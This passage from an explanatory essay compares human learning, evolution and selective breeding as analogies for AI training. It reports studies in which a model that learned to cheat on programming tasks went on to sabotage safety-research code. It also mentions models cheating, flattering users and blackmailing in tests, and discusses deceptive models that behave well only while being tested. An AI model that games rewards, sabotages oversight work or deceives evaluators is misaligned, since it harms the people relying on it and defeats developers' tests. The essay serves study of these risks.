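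Pope regards pretraining as another similarity between AI and people. He told the podcaster Daniel Filan in 2023 that the brain learns mostly by predicting what it will sense, and a little through reward. He thinks the best way to give an AI human values is to copy, as far as possible, the process that forms them in people, because nobody can list everything those values include. He compares this to copying a painting by hand, which may be less exact than photographing it but can reproduce brushwork that nobody thought to record.

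Pope and Turner find this hopeful because ordinary learning has already taken place in billions of people, most of whom came to care about somebody else. But copying the whole process would also mean copying the rewards, which developers do not do now.

Byrnes thinks pretraining has no real human counterpart, because a model can output the word it has predicted, while a person who predicts what someone will say has predicted a sound and needs quite different signals to move the larynx and produce it. He thinks language models are not ruthless by default because they imitate people, who mostly aren't ruthless. He expects this to change when developers build systems that can make discoveries far beyond what people have written, since he thinks a system can only make such discoveries by pursuing goals.

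A commenter on his essay objected that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of language model training. Reinforcement learning might build on the humanlike goals that imitation provides instead of replacing them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that imitation provides such goals. They argue that a model can predict what a friendly person will say without being friendly, just as it can predict what a drunk person will say without being drunk.

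Experiments suggest that both pretraining text and later rewards affect a model's behaviour. In March 2025 Turner suggested that writing about treacherous AI might teach models to act that way. Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score, based on their choices in written scenarios, from 45% to 9%. Documents about badly behaved AI raised it. Later training shrank these differences but did not remove them. The models were small and the scenarios were hypothetical, so the effect could be weaker in the agents that companies release.

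Rewards can also change behaviour far outside the tasks that earn them. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. It then tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials, although nobody had rewarded sabotage. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. Because the reward was the same both times, the difference probably came from associations in the pretraining text, where people who break rules often do other harmful things. As *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* notes, people do not usually change so broadly because of recent rewards.

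Some AI models have cheated, flattered users, or blackmailed people in tests. Yudkowsky and Soares count such cases as evidence of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is rare and recognisably human. The pretraining experiment makes their explanation more plausible, but blackmail is just as harmful when it resembles human behaviour.

### Choosing among trained models

Developers can train several versions of a model and release the one that does best in tests, which adds a stage of selection that raising a child does not have. Byrnes expected this kind of selection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, but did not count it in favour of the evolution analogy, because people would still design the inner algorithm and be able to understand it.

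When developers select among trained models, the quality of their tests is very important. Suppose 80 of 100 models misbehave openly, 18 behave well, and two behave well only during tests. Rejecting the 80 reduces the share of bad models from 82% to 10%, but it also raises the share of deceptive models from 2% to 10%, and the tests cannot distinguish these from the good ones. Developers usually compare far fewer models, so gradient descent matters much more than selection. But a similar problem arises whenever they keep adjusting one model until it passes.

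### A better comparison does not settle whether AI is safe

A human lifetime is the better comparison for how training changes a network, since both human learning and gradient descent directly change the connections that produce behaviour. But it is a poor guide to what values the network will end up with, because human rewards differ so much from those used in AI training and no child goes through anything like pretraining.

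Someone could fully accept the lifetime analogy and still expect AI to be dangerous. A child with strong psychopathic traits may have kind parents and years of human company, learn about the world much as other children do, and still grow up to understand other people's pain without being moved by it.

A version of the evolution analogy based on selective breeding could also lead someone to expect AI to be safe. Over thousands of years, selection turned wolves into dogs, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Breeders got roughly the behaviour they wanted because they controlled which animals reproduced and the conditions they lived in. But according to *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, a superintelligent dog that loved its owner might still decide to replace humanity with owners who had more time to play.
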